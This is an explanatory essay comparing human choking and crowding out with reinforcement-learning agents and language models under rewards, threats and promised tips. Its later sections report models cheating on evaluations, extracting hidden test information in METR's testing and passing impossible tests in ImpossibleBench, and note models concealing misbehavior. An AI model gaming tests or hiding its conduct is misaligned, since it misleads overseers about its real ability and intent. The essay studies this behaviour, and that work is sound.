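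As with the ant, the researchers measured the result they wanted, and it fell, so a flawed proxy can't explain the decline. But the cause must be different, because the model's weights do not change while it reasons. No units die, and the model does not lose its ability to learn. The decline does not carry over to the next question, and a user can avoid it by asking for less reasoning.

### How much this resembles choking

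Like the players in rural Madurai, these systems got worse on the rewarded measure itself, and they did so while doing more work, either more updates or longer reasoning. The collapsed networks had also stopped distinguishing one situation from another internally, much as the monkeys' planned reaches became harder to tell apart at the jackpot.

But the monkeys' jackpot trials were mixed at random with ordinary ones, and they still did well on the ordinary ones, so whatever went wrong passed within seconds. Dead units don't recover, so the ant's network needed fresh ones, while a smaller prize helps someone who chokes.

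The larger difference is that people choke when the stakes rise, while the ant got worse with more training at the same stakes. A meter of progress earned the same reward at step 20 million as at step 3 million. The network also doesn't receive the reward as an input while it acts. The reward only guides later changes to the weights, so a finished network would walk the same way if every reward were ten times larger. Larger rewards would hardly matter during training either, at least in Moalla's version of PPO, which rescales the estimated advantages of actions before using them and so would mostly cancel out the increase.

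Gema's counting questions came with no prize. None of these experiments showed choking in a model, which would require holding its training and the length of its reasoning constant, raising only the stakes, and finding that it did worse.

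## Models that know about the reward: promised tips and deliberate cheating

Unlike the ant's network, a language model takes text as input, and that text can mention a reward. A user can write that a perfect answer will earn a $200 tip, or that a poor one will get the model replaced. Researchers can therefore test a trained model for choking by changing only the stakes stated in the prompt.

A reward in training changes a model's weights whether or not the model knows about it, but a reward promised in a prompt doesn't change them, and the model never receives it. The promise might still work if training with rewards has taught the model to pursue rewards in general.

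### What a training reward teaches

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training with rewards will probably not produce this result. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the action, mostly ones about trash, such as recognizing it and picking it up. The AI may later learn that the button causes these updates, but no press has ever strengthened a plan to get at the button, so the AI has no particular reason to make one. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

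One reply is that training favors networks that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce networks that seek reward. Turner answers that training equally favors anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution favored bodies and brains that spread their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things.

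The argument covers training methods such as PPO, which do not plan ahead for reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question posted in response, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for many other algorithms. Turner also acknowledged a gap that matters more for chatbots, which is that he had not analyzed what happens when developers train a model on text before they start rewarding it. Unlike the trash-collecting AI, which starts out with no concept of reward, a language model has been trained on text about exams, bonuses and examiners. Its early attempts may therefore already include reasoning about what a grader will accept, and training can strengthen that reasoning too.

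On Turner's argument, then, we can't assume that a model trained with rewards will respond when offered one, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### Fifty cents for a right answer

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people try. One was almost the same as the MIT students' adding task. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts, so every average below is based on 3,680 answers.

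| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No mention of pay | 68.5% |
| States that there is no pay | 68.1% |
| Promises $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Says the model is a human participant, no pay | 68.6% |
| Says the model is a human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

The students in Haifa got about a fifth fewer answers right when they were offered a few cents per correct answer. The models showed neither a dip nor an improvement. If the answers are independent of one another, the results are consistent with the $0.50 promise lowering scores by up to 1.6 points or raising them by up to 2.6. The paper's own significance tests are less useful because some of the probabilities it lists are above 1, which is impossible.

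A model that reasons before it answers can write more or less, and the length of its reasoning can change its accuracy. Belotti and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that a model has no effort to adjust because each question triggers a fixed computation. Their experiment gave the models little room to vary their reasoning, because it set reasoning effort to "high" wherever that was adjustable and counted any response over about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) as wrong. It also tested only one rate of pay, so it could not have found a curve relating pay to performance.

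### A thousand lives for a better essay

Fifty cents may mean nothing to a language model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to find out what each model seemed to value before offering it as a reward. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from a terminal illness. They then fitted a score to each outcome, with a larger gap between two scores meaning that the model was more likely to choose the higher-scoring outcome. The scores correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices not used in the fitting.

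The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promises. If a change in the prompt makes no difference, entries written with and without it should each win half the time.

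| Prompt compared | With | Share of contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Same prompt without urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Success would fund something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a clear effect on any of the four tasks. Urging, however, had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Highly ranked outcomes also did no better than the plain prompt, which urging beat easily, so the models could have written better than they did.

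Zhou and Ackerman compared offers of increasing value to the same competition with nothing at stake. Most important for choking, they found no trend in either direction as the stakes grew. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better writing than having nothing at stake.

The judges tended to prefer longer texts, and urging made the failure reports about 66 words longer, so part of the gain may be due to length. But that would not explain why promises had no effect. The models did respond to the outcomes described in the prompts, because they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Training has probably taught them to avoid helping such causes, so the worse writing is closer to a refusal than to a loss of interest.

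Neither experiment can show how a model would respond to stakes that were real to it. Unlike the students in Nairobi, the models had no reason to believe the offer. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, and found that a promise of money did change behavior, but mainly the choice of task. When a model could pick one of two tasks and was promised $1,000 for completing one of them, it picked that task much more often. The promise had mixed effects on effort and quality during the task, as judged by another language model. A threat to take money away usually had a larger effect than a promise to pay it, whereas in people a strong dislike of losses was associated with choking.

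Only the discouraging prompts had a consistent effect on quality. One told the model that the task was probably too hard and that there was no point in trying, and the models then wrote shorter and worse answers. Nahum and colleagues interpret this as reduced motivation. A simpler explanation is that the models treated the prompt as an instruction not to try.

### Two claimed curves

Two papers report an inverted U in language models and compare it to the Yerkes-Dodson law. In *StressPrompt* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, scored best on a standard set of tests when its prompts conveyed moderate stress, and worse when they conveyed little or a lot. This is the closest match to the textbook curve, but stress is not a reward. Prompts that convey more stress also use different words, and using "world-class" instead of "skilled" was enough to change results, so the curve may reflect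 the prompts' wording.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 characters in a simulated world and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet decide what each would do. The characters gathered food, moved, fought and traded, and each needed a fixed amount of food every turn to stay alive. Pasichnyk raised that amount and counted the trades.

| Food cost per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn | Alive at the end |
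|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11, 12 | 60 | 0.18, 0.20 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 1 |

The number of trades peaks at a cost of 5 and falls at higher costs, largely because the characters starve. At a cost of 7, the harshest condition, the game ended after 20 turns. Until then, the characters completed about 4 trades for every 100 actions, compared with fewer than 2 at a cost of 2, the mildest condition.

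The peak rests on a single game, as Pasichnyk acknowledges, since only the lowest food cost had a second run. Raising the food cost also makes the world harsher without making success worth more, so the experiment is better described as a test of scarcity than of stakes. The number of survivors, the nearest thing to a goal, fell almost steadily as the cost rose.

### Work nobody asked for

Crowding out is harder to look for in models than choking, because a model has no free time in which researchers can observe what it does for fun. The nearest equivalent is work that it does during a task without being asked. No published experiment seems to have offered a model a reward and measured how much less of that work it did.

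The closest evidence is a test of threats in *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026), by an independent researcher. Programmers share prompts that threaten a model with replacement, hoping to get more thorough work. WUJI gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging tasks from a real program and counted the problems it found that the task description had not mentioned. The figures are averages over five runs of all nine tasks.

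| Prompt | Steps taken | Problems in the description | Problems not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.6 | 30.4 | 38.6 |
| Threatening | 30.8 | 31.4 | 42.4 |
| Trusting | 48.0 | 34.8 | 48.2 |

A threat is a kind of fine, and the fines in Haifa led more parents to come late. If threats crowded out work the model wasn't asked to do, it should have found fewer unmentioned problems when threatened than with the plain prompt. It found slightly more, but there were so few runs that the data are consistent with anything from about 6 fewer to 14 more.

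WUJI attributes the trusting prompt's much better results to trust. But that prompt also contained a five-step debugging method, so the model may have done better because its instructions were better. WUJI also designed the prompt, chose the tasks and decided which problems counted as unmentioned. The figures from an earlier round are inconsistent too, since they list 51 hidden problems for the trusting prompt out of a total of 33.

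WUJI's task would suit a proper test. A researcher could promise nothing, a little or a lot for each problem in the description, and see whether the model still reported the other problems. To tell crowding out from a simple shift of attention to the paid problems, the researcher would then have to withdraw the offer and set another task, much as Deci stopped paying his students. Both tasks would have to be in the same conversation, because a promise doesn't change the model's weights and so can't affect a new conversation.

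### Eleven hours, or more than 270

Promises seem to have little effect on models, but models sometimes cheat to get a passing score. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The test estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR counts as cheating any attempt to improve the result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In some tasks, the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

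| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows why the scoring of cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent and its time horizon is below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 30 hours. If the four tasks are left out, the rate is 50 percent and the horizon is exactly 30 hours.

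Counting cheating as success is wrong if the goal is to learn what the model can do, because it rewards a high score that no one can use. Counting it as failure, which gives METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours, assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. It may have been able to solve some, so that figure is probably too low. Leaving the cheating out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, and it leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

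OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and the post is unflattering to OpenAI.

METR could count only the cheating it detected. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids that problem by altering coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Even with prompts designed to minimize cheating, GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 54.0 percent of the tasks in one set. Models cheated less on another set, based on different coding problems.

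More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. These comparisons cannot show how more training affects cheating, because models from different years and companies differ in much more than the amount of training. Measuring that effect would require saving copies of one model throughout its training and testing each copy on the same impossible tasks.

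Measuring the effect of stakes needs a separate experiment in which one finished model attempts impossible tasks and only the promised reward or threat changes. The writing contests suggest that a larger promised reward might have little effect on cheating, and that a direct instruction to pass at all costs might have a much larger one. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

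### What would show intent

Gaming has to be done knowingly, as it was by staff at Wells Fargo, so best-of-*n* selection doesn't count. A model that works on a task for hours, reads its instructions and reacts to its test results is a more plausible candidate for gaming.

Breaking an explicit rule is some evidence of deliberate cheating, but less than it seems. In *ImpossibleBench* the tests conflict with the instructions, and a programmer might reasonably guess that the instructions were out of date. A model that passes has put the tests first, but it may have done so by mistake. When METR's tasks forbid a strategy and the model uses it anyway, an honest misunderstanding is harder to believe.

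A model's written reasoning is more direct evidence. METR had access to it and found substantial reasoning about the evaluation itself. But training shapes this reasoning too, and a sentence about the grader may not be what caused the cheating. The reasoning is most informative if developers have not punished the model for what it writes there. METR praises OpenAI for avoiding such punishment, because it could teach a model to hide its intentions.

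The best evidence against the bank's employees was that they concealed what they did. METR lists concealing misbehavior among the tendencies it saw in models, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI reported to it. But a model might have learned to conceal in the same way it learned to cheat, because answers that looked clean scored well in training.

A better test is whether the model cheats only when cheating would raise its score. A model that has picked up a habit of writing code to fit particular tests should do it even where no test will run. If it cheats only when there is a test to pass and the trick would work, it is responding to the grader and not just acting out of habit, though this would not show that it knows it is doing wrong.

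These results don't refute Turner. METR was testing a finished model, so passing earned no training reward and changed no weights, yet the model still cheated. It was trying to pass the test. Passing had presumably gone along with reward in training, and Turner expected trained agents to pursue something of that kind. He was less prepared for models that already understood graders before their first reward. The distinction between pursuing a pass and pursuing reward matters little to a developer, because a model with either aim will neglect the task just as readily.
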